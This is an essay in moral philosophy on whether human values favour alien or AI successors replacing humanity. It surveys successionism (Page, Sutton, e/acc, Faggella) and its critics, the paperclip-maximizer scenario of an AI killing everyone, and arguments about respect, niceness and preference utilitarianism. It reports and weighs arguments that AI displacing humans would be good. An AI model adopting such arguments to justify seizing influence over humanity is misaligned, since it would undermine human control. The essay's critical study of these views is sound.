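# Whether Human Values Endorse the Flourishing of Alien Successors

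## The question and the terms it needs

Minds of another kind could replace humanity as the main influence on its part of the universe, and people who study the long-run future disagree about whether this would be a loss. A *successor* here means any such population of minds, artificial or otherwise non-human. Most of the debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though the same question would arise with extraterrestrials. Some writers would consider a thriving successor good news even if no human could understand its interests and no humans survived, while others would count that future among the worst possible. They disagree partly about what such minds would be like and partly about whether human values endorse the flourishing of something so alien.

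The best-known clash between the two attitudes took place at a birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. As Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, tell it, Elon Musk and Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google, sat down by a fire pit after dinner and argued about where AI would lead. Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines eventually. One day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, he said, and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over the digital life-forms of the future. (The usual spelling is "speciesist", a word from the animal-rights debate that copies the form of "racist".)

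Accounts of the argument differ. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Musk dated it to 2015 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of that insult. This account of the company's founding suits his lawsuit, in which he accuses it of betraying its mission. Page's side comes from other people's memories. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls him arguing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, a line that appears in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Musk had most reason to reject the claim that this step is desirable, which is separate from the claim that it is natural.

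In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the essayist Scott Alexander at first saw the disagreement between Page and Musk as an unbridgeable difference in values, but then noticed that he could take either side depending on the story he imagined. In his optimistic story, AIs are like people, only smarter, with hopes that are strange to us but recognizable as hopes. AIs and humans coexist peacefully for a while, and some merge. Eventually the machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy, while the remaining humans stay on Earth or die out. The new civilization remembers its human forebears fondly and goes its own way. It still makes art, though that art may be as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. It also has squabbling political factions and monuments to the great robots of the past.

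In the pessimistic story, a *paperclip maximizer* kills everyone. This imagined agent wants only as many paperclips as possible, and is the standard example in these debates of a successor with worthless ends. In Alexander's version the agent isn't conscious, and neither are the subordinate centers it sets up because signals can't travel faster than light. It does science only to improve its paperclip machinery, and it makes no art. It erases the records of human history because they contain usable atoms, leaving a galaxy of paperclips and no conscious beings. Alexander expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two stories, and he would call it catastrophic or basically fine depending on which features, such as consciousness and art, it took from each.

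### Successionism

Page's attitude is now called *successionism*, the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Jan Kulveit defines the term more broadly in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), including ideologies in which replacement is merely inevitable. This broader definition needs some care, since an event can be both inevitable and terrible.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, holds both views and keeps them fairly distinct. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for inevitability in four steps:

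- No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
- They won't stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Succession to AI or AI-augmented humans then follows. Patel accepted all four steps. Someone who dreads succession could accept them too, because none of them is about whether it would be good. Sutton gives other reasons for thinking it would be. He said that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that success would be an achievement to celebrate. He also asked listeners to set aside being human and take "the point of view of the universe", from which designed minds look like a great new stage after stars, planets and life.

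Sutton's statements elsewhere differ in tone. An abstract for one of his talks, in *The future of AI*, recommends embracing the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he accepts that AIs may "displace us from existence" and thinks we should not resist. At a 2023 conference in Toronto, described in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he suggested that some AIs might live among people more like citizens than tools, with goals that need not match ours. He was more guarded with Patel, saying that succession could turn out well or badly and that change should be voluntary.

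Others reach a similar view from different starting points. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes, thought of future machines as our "mind children", and so as heirs. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organizes symposia on what he calls a Worthy Successor, an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it, and asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it further.

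Nobody has a good count of successionists. Vox's reporter attended Faggella's New York symposium in September 2025, met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and concluded that the view is not fringe. But an invitation-only event on the subject is a poor sample, and people may attend without agreeing. Several guests were transhumanists, who want to re-engineer the species but keep some version of it going. Others were posthumanists, who hope for descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. One researcher at a major AI company said he would be fine with human extinction, since AIs train on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls the position niche but says it has "influential believers". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the same newspaper, according to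 Futurism, that the believers are few but well placed, which seems the safest reading of the evidence.

Kulveit mainly wants to explain why the idea spreads. People who build AI often know the arguments that it is dangerous, and he suggests that successionism relieves the strain of this conflict by letting them see themselves as heroes. A commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same piece about AI safety. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but explaining its appeal can't establish that, and he doesn't offer the explanation as a refutation.

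### Value and those who value

There may be no "point of view of the universe" of the kind Sutton invokes. Vox's reporter offers the alternative that value is "always value to someone". On this assumption, things are good or bad only by the standards of beings who value things, and people who ask whether some future would be good are applying human standards. Several theories in metaethics, the study of what moral claims amount to, are compatible with this assumption. To call a thing good may be to report what one wants, to express an attitude, or to make a claim about what one would want with more knowledge and more time to think. These theories differ on what it takes to be wrong about value, among other things, but each leaves open whether human standards favor the flourishing of minds very unlike ours, so we can take up that question without first choosing a theory.

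On this assumption, Page can no longer appeal to cosmic evolution as an authority above both sides, but he can still argue that Musk has misread what human beings, Musk included, care about. Sutton makes a similar argument. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them or to regard them with horror as something foreign. Patel replied that kinship settles little, since the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand them power.

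*Human standards* are the standards by which humans judge outcomes. The phrase can mean present standards, which people hold now, or reflective standards, which they would hold if they knew more and thought longer. A person might recoil today from a civilization of merged minds but come to admire it after learning what that life is like. Another might find a robot society charming until they learned that its members felt nothing.

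A mind's *chosen ends* are what it wants and pursues, whether or not anyone else values them. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter morally for their own sake. Most people now think a dog is a moral patient and a thermostat is not. A mind may have chosen ends without being a moral patient. For example, a paperclip maximizer pursues its end with great skill, but if it has no experiences, it is unclear whether anyone could wrong it by getting in the way.

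A successor need not kill its predecessors. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans may well survive but no longer have much influence on events. Humans who merge with machines are harder to classify, and both Page and Sutton rely on them in their arguments. Alexander doubts that merging will let anyone avoid the question. People have never merged with swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could implant some tools if anyone wanted them to. For about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and engines beat engines alone, but after that the human added nothing.

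### Two senses of "cosmopolitan"

People who would welcome strange successors often describe their values as *cosmopolitan*, meaning that they give weight to the lives and ends of minds very different from their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, explained in *Cosmopolitan value*, what we value now may cover less than what we would predictably come to value with better knowledge, longer thought and changes to ourselves that we considered right. An alien civilization could look bizarre, with hardly anything in it that we knew how to care about, and we could still value its galaxy as highly as our own once we understood it.

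The other sense of "cosmopolitan" draws on history. People have repeatedly met strangers, found their ways repugnant or baffling, and later extended moral concern to them. Looking back, they call this moral progress. A cosmopolitan in this sense learns from the pattern and accepts in advance that other beings may have valuable lives even when we can't yet see the value.

The senses support different degrees of confidence. The historical lesson generalizes from cases in which people misjudged other human beings, with whom they had a great deal in common. It gives a reason to distrust one's first reaction to an alien mind, but that reason weakens the less the mind resembles the humans in those cases. The reflective sense contains a test that a successor could fail, because full understanding might confirm the first reaction. Yudkowsky imagines alignment theorists making this point to their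 critics. They say that they too grew up on science fiction about friendly aliens and mistreated robots, and that they would be happy with a weird galactic civilization of non-organic beings. But they predict that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't build one, and that anyone who saw the result clearly would be as horrified as they are. In this account, the two camps share their values and disagree about the facts. That may be too generous to the critics, because a successionist who values intelligence as such, whatever it does, would still disagree after accepting the theorists' forecast.

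### Three questions and three answers

The argument by the fire pit mixed several questions together. One is whether the flourishing of alien minds is good by human standards. This question doesn't depend on what people would have to give up, because they can ask it about a distant galaxy that will never have anything to do with them.

Whether humans should accept being replaced by such minds is a separate question. Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens presumably have hopes and dreams, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to win. Anyone who agrees rejects replacement, but need not deny that the aliens' lives have worth.

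Finally, there is the factual question of whether a given successor would flourish or would instead resemble the maximizer. Kulveit complains that successionist arguments often skip this question, moving from the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the assumption that the forms likely to arrive if no one tries to prevent them are good.

There are three main answers. The most permissive is to welcome any successor, on the grounds that preferring our own kind of mind is a prejudice, or that greater intelligence is worth having in any form. The e/acc website comes about as close to this answer as anyone does. In a passage Alexander quotes, it disclaims affinity even for "the human mind structure". Most other successionists attach conditions. Faggella wants a worthy successor and talks of preserving consciousness, and Sutton wants the change to be voluntary.

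A second answer is to welcome successors that share some *core of human concern*, a set of goods such as consciousness, love or curiosity, and to regard any others as a disaster. Alexander gives this answer. He would be comfortable ceding the future to some AIs, but he thinks they "won't appear by default". The alignment theorists in Yudkowsky's entry also give this answer. People who hold this view can disagree widely about what the core contains, and those with a short enough list come close to Faggella's position.

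The remaining answer is that humanity should not welcome any successor as its replacement. Vox reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who spoke at Faggella's symposium, wants AI to stay a tool for human flourishing. Kulveit offers several reasons for refusing a replacement. Most people want their children to inherit the future, and overriding that wish would probably take force or trickery. People alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come after them. We also understand consciousness and value too poorly to know what we would be destroying. People who hold this view can still delight in alien minds as neighbors. Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might someday choose, after reflection, to hand over to a successor, but he thinks we should first find out how wise humanity can become.

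## Human standards need not be about humans

If value depends on those who value things, and the standards we judge by are human, it can seem to follow that only human beings and whatever serves them have value. A civilization of alien minds would then be worthless unless humans got something out of it, however happy or wise its members were. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), knew of nobody who had written out the premises of this reasoning, so they did it themselves. Slightly simplified, their version is:

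- What valuers prefer determines what has value.
- Valuers' interests determine what they prefer.
- The valuers are humans.
- Therefore, human interests determine what has value.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The Routleys had minor complaints about two premises. People sometimes prefer what they value less, as many smokers do, so the argument should start from what people value rather than what they prefer. Also, some valuers may not be human. But a defender can reword the premise about preferences, and we can grant that the valuers are human because our question concerns human standards. The serious mistake is the claim that valuers' interests determine what they prefer or value.

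The Routleys compared this claim to a step in a familiar argument for egoism. Egoists say that people always act on their own preferences, and that those preferences always reflect self-interest, so everyone is selfish. Most philosophers think this argument confuses two meanings of "interest", which can be a person's advantage or anything the person cares about. People often prefer things that are not to their advantage. Preferences do always reflect interests in the second sense, but only because the word is then so broad that nothing could count against the claim. The argument about human value relies on the same two meanings, applied to a group instead of an individual.

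### The forest nobody will visit

Suppose a woman gives her savings to protect a forest so remote that no one will ever visit it, and suppose the forest makes no difference to the climate, medicine or anything else people need. She values the forest even though saving it benefits neither her nor any other human.

An egoist might reply that she is buying the pleasure of knowing that the forest exists. To test this, suppose she must choose between the forest surviving while she believes loggers have cleared it, and loggers clearing it while she believes it is safe. If she wanted only the pleasure, she would choose the second. Many people who care about forests would not. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point in *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?* He wrote that people who object to some damage to nature would not be consoled by a guarantee that nobody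 would ever know about it.

If we call the forest's survival one of her "interests" simply because she cares about it, then the argument's conclusion is only that what humans value determines what has value by human standards. That is a platitude, and it gives us no reason to think that humans value only themselves.

O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, describes the mistake as confusing the *source* of value, whoever does the valuing, with its *object*, whatever they value. He illustrates the difference with emotivism, the theory that moral statements express attitudes rather than state facts. On this theory, calling something good is a bit like cheering for it. An emotivist can cheer for her great-grandchildren living without poverty after her death. She can equally cheer for rainforests existing after the last human has died. She has these attitudes now, but what she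 values can exist at any time and need not include people.

We can also deplore, by our own standards now, the last man on Earth destroying a rainforest as his final act. This answers some critics who say that if humans are the source of all value, he does nothing wrong, because nobody will be left to value the world. In the same way, someone alive today can hope that a galaxy of strange minds will flourish long after humans are gone.

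The distinction shows only that such a hope is coherent, not that anyone has it or should have it. O'Neill points out that neither objectivism nor subjectivism about the source of value determines which things have value. The philosopher W. D. Ross, whom he cites as an objectivist, thought that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. Likewise, a person could believe that all value comes from human attitudes and have attitudes that favor only humans.

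Christine Korsgaard, interpreting Kant, gives a more sophisticated argument that the source of value is also what has value. She argues that our ends become good because we rationally choose them, so we must credit ourselves with the power to confer value, and that this power gives us our own worth. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) strongly disagrees, discussing Maria von Herbert, a young woman who wrote to Kant in the 1790s that nothing attracted her any longer and that she felt superfluous. If people have worth because they confer value on things, it is hard to explain why someone who no longer values anything should still have worth. Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument favors beings that choose ends for reasons, whatever their species, and these could include an alien successor.

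### The human prejudice

Williams had a better case for giving humans a special place, because it doesn't confuse where human values come from with what they are about. He accepted that environmental policies need not favor only human beings, but insisted that our reasons for looking beyond human interests must be ones that humans can make part of their lives. *The Human Prejudice* (2006) defends the special concern people have for one another as humans.

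Williams rejected any cosmic point of view. He argued that people who put humans first need only believe that humans matter more *to us*, not that they matter more to the universe, as some critics assume. Other critics call this preference a prejudice like racism, but he thought the two worked differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they usually resorted to false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. If we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

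Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher and critic of speciesism, would base the seriousness of killing on capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asked why these capacities should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we care about them, being human should count too, since we also care about human beings. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again relies on the cosmic point of view.

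He then turned to aliens. He had given a version of the argument as a lecture at Princeton, and The Daily Princetonian's *finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002) reports his complaint that aliens in science fiction typically either want to wipe us out or are cute and, underneath, much like us. His own, harder case involves aliens who are reasonable and benevolent, and who have run peaceful societies far more successfully than we have. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities.

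Williams expected humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which he compared to loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group. The collaborators would appeal to principles they shared with the aliens. If the aliens concluded that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone, the collaborators might feel reluctant, but they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?"

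This is a good defense of loyalty. Someone who sides with humanity against these aliens has not made a mistake about the cosmos, and doesn't need to justify the choice by listing admirable human capacities. But the story is about a conflict, and people can take one side in a conflict while valuing what is on the other. A father who would rescue his own daughter before a stranger's can still be glad that the stranger's daughter is happy. It is a separate question whether loyalty also gives humans a good reason to refuse replacement. Williams himself considered sympathy for other animals part of a humane outlook, and he allowed that we might one day meet creatures whose view of us we could respect.

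### What counts as human

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied to Williams in a 2010 essay about what we would owe to enhanced beings. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes the reply at length and defends Williams against it. Savulescu argues that species membership depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and that neither matters morally in itself. He imagines that we discover half the population is made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't mind very much, and from this he infers that species can't be what we care about.

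Grau answers with an idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita and from Cora Diamond, another of Williams's defenders. The moral concept of a human being grew out of how people respond to one another, long before they knew about genes, and it is not a biological category. One of Diamond's examples is that we don't eat our dead. A list of valuable capacities doesn't explain our refusal, because a corpse can't reason or feel. Grau notes that Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also denies that Williams relied on a simple biological concept. On this reading, our silicon neighbors would be human in the sense that matters.

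This answers the charge that Williams's position is arbitrary, but it also makes the position less hostile to successors than it first appears. If a neighbor made of silicon can be one of us, perhaps artificial minds that shared enough of our life could be too. A paperclip maximizer would not share enough of it, but there could be many minds between these cases about which people loyal to humanity would disagree.

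Savulescu also thinks that pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. If reasons depended on what people cared about, he says, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that Williams allowed people to acquire new concerns through deliberation and imagination, so an indifferent parent may well have a reason to care. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't cover parents whom no amount of reflection would move.

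If there is no value apart from valuers, Savulescu's more useful claim is that people care about the capacities that make someone a person. He points out that doctors disconnect feeding tubes from patients in a persistent vegetative state. Grau doubts this shows that we place no value on those patients' lives, and he thinks many everyday practices show that we value people simply as human beings. Both may be partly right, since people can value humanity and also value consciousness or reason wherever they find them.

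Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resisting the aliens. Grau considers this a change of subject, since Williams had asked whether resistance could be *morally* justified without loyalty to humans. But Savulescu also says that we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. Singer calls the scenario fantastic, but says that if removing our species really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should set aside our tribal instincts and do what is right. Both men are humans trying to persuade other humans. Their answers may be wrong, but we can't show that by assuming that human standards always favor humans.

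### Goods that only posthumans can enjoy

Agar (2010), in *Humanity's End*, connects human standards with human lives in another way. He opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond present human capacities. His argument rests on *species-relativism*, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. He argues that radically enhanced people would probably no longer belong to our species, so their lives could be worse by our standards even if they were delighted with them. By the same reasoning, posthumans might find nothing worth having in experiences that we treasure.

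John Danaher reconstructs the argument in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). To make it work, he adds the premise that humans should pursue policies that promote or honor their values and avoid policies that don't. Even then, the possibility that posthuman lives lack value for us seems too weak a reason to rule out enhancement. To strengthen the case, Agar appeals to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who defend a policy that has some chance of a very bad outcome. Danaher replies that the principle is only a template until someone specifies which harms count, how good the evidence must be and what precautions to take.

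Danaher also asks why we shouldn't switch to a perspective from which posthuman lives are valuable. Agar answers that the boundary between species is more likely to matter morally than the boundary between cultures. He accepts that different species may share some experiences, such as pain.

Perhaps we don't need to switch perspectives. Saying that an experience "lacks value for" humans could mean that a human would gain nothing by having it, or that humans have no reason to be glad when anyone has it. A dog gets great satisfaction from sniffing a lamppost. Most people would think their own lives had gone badly wrong if this became their main pleasure, but they are still pleased that the dog enjoys its walk. Agar's species-relativism gives us a reason not to become posthuman, which is the main thing he wants to show. It would prevent us from valuing posthuman lives only if we could value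 only goods that we could enjoy ourselves, and the woman with the forest is already a counterexample to that.

We can usually tell when a dog is happy. But if a posthuman's pleasures were so remote from ours that we couldn't recognize them, we might be willing to value its flourishing but unable to tell whether it was flourishing. We would have to rely on indirect evidence, including the posthuman's own testimony. This is a problem about knowledge, and it would be just as worrying for someone who valued all happy lives equally as for Agar.

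### "Valuable to us"

Sigal Samuel, the Vox reporter who attended the Worthy Successor symposium, makes a short case for taking humanity's side. When successionists say that a more valuable species could take our place, she asks, "more valuable to whom?" She assumes that value is always value to someone, and adds that "we're valuable to us."

This means that Page can't appeal to cosmic evolution as an authority. It also means that humans don't have to prove they are the best possible carriers of consciousness before they may care about their own survival.

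It doesn't follow that *only* we are valuable to us. Children, dogs and forests are valuable to us too, and alien minds could be. The slogan also leaves open how much we value ourselves compared with anything else. And it is awkward to use against successors, because if value is always value to someone, the lives of conscious successors could be valuable to *them*, just as ours are to us. Humans could acknowledge this without caring about it, but they could also care, as many people already do when other creatures' lives go well by those creatures' own standards.

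The meaning of "us" is also unclear. Samuel rejects the idea that humanity has a fixed set of traits to preserve. She says people have always been changing themselves, citing the farming diets that reshaped our jaws and the algorithms now reshaping our attention, and she accepts that we can't expect humans to look the same in a thousand or a million years. So before we can apply "we're valuable to us" to the distant future, we need to know which of our descendants, biological or otherwise, we would count as "us" and what we would hope for the rest.

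Whether human values endorse the flourishing of alien successors depends on what people care about, now or after reflection. They might care only about humans, or about any mind that can enjoy its life, or about much more than that. Protecting an unvisited forest is an easier case because a forest doesn't want anything. A successor would have its own goals, and someone who would gladly protect the forest might see no value in them.

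## Respecting what other minds choose and promoting what is good

Suppose a woman thinks her brother is wasting his life on model trains. If she drives him to the train fair anyway because the trains matter to him, she is *respecting* his goal, which means leaving room for it or helping him with it on his own terms. If she tries to steer him toward something she considers more worthwhile, she is *promoting* a good, which means trying to bring about as much of it as possible. Most people do some of each. But the two attitudes can lead to opposite decisions about an alien civilization, so it matters how far human standards include each.

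In *Consequentialism* (1991), the philosopher Philip Pettit drew a related distinction between *honoring* and *promoting* a value. A summary of that essay, *Consequentialism by Philip Pettit* (2009), gives his example of someone who thinks the study of history is the ultimate good. She could honor this value by becoming a historian. To promote it, she would do whatever led to the most study of history, which might mean going into business and paying the salaries of ten historians. Consequentialists think the right action is the one that best promotes the good. They needn't be utilitarians, because they can recognize goods other than happiness, as Pettit explains in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*.

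Pacifism is a harder case, which Pettit (2000) discusses in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*. A pacifist who honors nonviolence won't fight, even if her refusal leads to more violence overall, while one who promotes nonviolence would fight a war that really would end all wars. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second.

Someone who leaves an alien's paperclips alone may think them worthless. She is honoring something like freedom or mutual respect, rather than the paperclips, by practicing it toward the alien. A person can also promote freedom. If she wanted as little interference in the galaxy as possible, she might attack one meddlesome species to protect ten others. Someone who honored freedom would be much more reluctant to attack a species that had done nothing to her.

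### The peaceful paperclippers

Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow-moving aliens, whose society has an equivalent of factory farming. He wanted Fridman to feel tempted to take over their world. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, changes the example in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). His aliens are peaceful paperclippers. Their civilization contains no suffering and very little happiness, and they spend all their resources on paperclips. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that Fridman should mostly leave these aliens alone. Fridman might escape to another planet, but he shouldn't overthrow their government and convert their factories to make something more fun.

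Someone who cared only about promoting goods would see the factories as an enormous waste, because the same metal and energy could support music, friendship or a great many happy minds. If she could convert them safely, she would have every reason to do it. The aliens would object, but that would matter to her only if they got in her way or became unhappy, and these aliens feel very little. She would consider the atoms in their bodies wasted too. Carlsmith points out that, in theory, a classical utilitarian with enough power would replace everyone with whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently, and in this respect would behave much like a paperclip maximizer.

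She might still have practical reasons to hold back. Conquest would take a lot of resources, the aliens might retaliate, and she could be wrong about how little they feel. But she would lose these reasons as she became more powerful and better informed. In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a later book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pettit argues that respecting others requires being disposed not to interfere with them across a range of situations, including many where interfering would do more good. So if she spares the factories only because an invasion would take too many resources, she doesn't respect the aliens.

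A consequentialist could count respect for other minds' choices among the goods she promotes. A takeover would then be bad in one way even if nobody suffered, but enough happiness could still outweigh that. She would also still violate one species' freedom if doing so prevented two similar violations elsewhere.

Carlsmith's change to the example also helps explain why Yudkowsky's version is persuasive. Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* likewise has humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children. People who would intervene in these cases may be trying to protect victims, which doesn't show that they would intervene to stop aliens from using their resources badly. I suspect most readers would no longer support conquest if there were no victims, though nobody seems to have surveyed them. How far respect extends to ends that harm others is a further question.

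Pettit's main argument for promoting goods is that it is simpler. People who want to honor some goods, such as friendship, usually want to promote others, such as prosperity, so they need two kinds of response where a consequentialist needs one. He also complains that they give no good reason for treating the two groups differently. Simplicity would be a stronger argument if we were looking for a law of nature. If the standards are human, they are as complicated as what people care about, and people seem to care in both ways. A consequentialist could reply that we would drop one of the two responses after more reflection, but she would need to show that we would drop honoring.

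Railton (1984) gives consequentialists a better reply in *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality*. He says they have their own notion of respect, on which everyone's good has an equal claim on us. When a critic objects that a consequentialist would manipulate someone, the consequentialist can answer that the critic would fail to help someone else. This reply is strong if the paperclippers' factories could feed starving people, but much weaker in Carlsmith's example, where nobody is starving. A conversion would mostly benefit happy minds that don't exist yet, and it is hard to say whom we fail by not creating them.

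### Niceness and meddling

Carlsmith uses *niceness* to mean responding directly to the preferences of others. The aliens don't want to die, and this is itself a reason not to kill them, regardless of how much happiness their lives contain. Stronger reasons can outweigh it, and a nice person doesn't have to adopt the aliens' preferences as her own. But she won't enslave or oppress them, and she will help them on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice. Carlsmith thinks humans should try to be the sort of creatures that aliens wouldn't dread creating.

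To explain the part of niceness that involves leaving others alone, he imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend their own money on boxes of paperclips that fill their garages and backyards. Their neighbors listen to noise music, collect stamps or watch bad television while drunk. A liberal, meaning someone who believes in wide personal freedom, would ask whether the sect is breaking laws or hurting anyone and, if not, would regard what its members do at home as their own business.

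A *meddling preference* is a preference about what others do within a sphere that properly belongs to them, most clearly their homes and bodies. Wanting your neighbor to give up stamp collecting is meddling, unlike wanting him not to steal your car. Pettit makes the related claim that acting on preferences for how other people behave often makes one a "nosy parker" and a poor fellow citizen. Theories that rank whole worlds by how much happiness or beauty they contain tend to be meddling, because each person's sphere is part of the world and could nearly always contain more.

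It is sometimes hard to say what belongs to whom. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether one may tax rich paperclippers to help poor agents who want staples. Parents have considerable authority over their children but may not abuse them in private. Carlsmith claims that human ethics already contains some lines between what is one's own and what isn't, and that a paperclip maximizer doesn't recognize any. He doesn't claim that humans have settled these matters or that other intelligent beings would draw the lines where we do.

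The sect is a harder case if it prospers. Suppose its members are so productive and well organized that they gradually become the most powerful group on Earth, entirely by fair means, and everyone else gets richer along the way. Suppose we also somehow know that they will never turn on their neighbors. Other people keep backyards that are very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but quite different from mass murder, since nobody owns the distant galaxies. Those who prefer joy and beauty may compete for those galaxies, but they don't have the same justification for violence as people defending their homes.

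This limits what we can conclude about successors from respect for other minds. Respect protects what a mind already has, and most of what a successor would eventually use doesn't belong to anyone yet. A liberal can defend her neighbor's right to his paperclips without believing that they improve the world, and she can respect the sect and still hope that someone else gets to the galaxies first.

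Niceness goes a little beyond tolerance. If the aliens' preferences have weight of their own, there is some reason to prefer a world in which they get their paperclips, other things being equal. This is a kind of endorsement, but Carlsmith doesn't say how strong it is, and his view of the galaxies suggests that joy and beauty can easily outweigh it. He also warns that a future could respect everyone's property and laws while love, joy and even consciousness vanished from it. To prevent that, some of those with power have to care about such things.

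Carlsmith is unusually open to respecting agents that aren't conscious. He worries that our concept of consciousness is too confused to settle which agents deserve respect. Aliens with a slightly different concept might examine us, conclude that we lack whatever they consider essential, and feel free to do as they like with us. He would be much happier to insist on consciousness, or whatever related property matters, when choosing what to create himself. So one could create only conscious minds and still respect unconscious ones that already existed. Many people will find it puzzling to respect agents that can't experience how they are treated. If they are right, we owe the peaceful paperclippers respect only because they feel at least a little.

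### Giving weight only to preferences

Preference utilitarianism, the extreme version of giving weight to what others want, is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, without judging which preferences are worth having. Its appeal is partly democratic. Philosophy Now's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* explains that it gives highbrows no special standing, so stock car racing can be as good as poetry. Tomasik, in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, has strong intuitions for and against it but leans toward a version that counts the preferences people would have on reflection.

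In Pettit's terms, this is a theory about promoting a good, here the satisfaction of preferences. It therefore lacks the spheres that protected the sect's backyards. If enough distant aliens wanted the paperclippers' factories to make staples, their meddling preferences could outweigh the paperclippers' own, and the theory could recommend a takeover even though it looks like pure deference to others.

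Carlsmith rejects it because of what it implies about possible people, paperclippers and sadists, which he discusses in an earlier essay. Possible people matter here because a choice about successors is partly a choice about which preferences will exist. Suppose we could build a paperclip maximizer, or use the same materials to make more paperclips than it would produce in its lifetime. The maximizer would care about paperclips, not about existing, so if we count the preferences of minds we might create, we would satisfy its preferences best by making the paperclips ourselves and never building it. There are also infinitely many possible minds, with every possible set of goals, and it is unclear whether taking all of them into account would favor any particular choice.

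We could avoid this by counting a mind's preferences only if that mind comes to exist. But then creating vast numbers of tiny agents whose only wish is for two plus two to equal four would do a great deal of good. We could instead count only frustrated preferences, so that creating satisfied minds adds no value, but then an empty universe would be better than a utopia in which one minor preference is frustrated.

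Paperclippers that already exist raise a simpler problem. If distant star systems contained enough of them, the best way to satisfy preferences overall would be for Earth to stop curing diseases and build paperclip factories, even though the paperclippers would never meet us or find out what we did. Carlsmith would happily make a few paperclips for a robot that longed for them, but he wouldn't give up everything he loves to serve whichever goals happened to be most common in the universe.

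The problem is worse with sadists. Suppose an enormous number of them, scattered across the galaxy, want someone to suffer in a particular patch of desert that none of them will ever see. If there are enough of them and they want it badly enough, their preferences outweigh the victim's. He concludes that we can't help others without relying on our own view of what is worth having. He compares himself to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees. Such a helper doesn't force apples on anyone, but he will do more for those who want apples than for those who want something he cares nothing about.

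In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism but excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill toward others. In his view, a sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of the sadist's personality should carry no weight.

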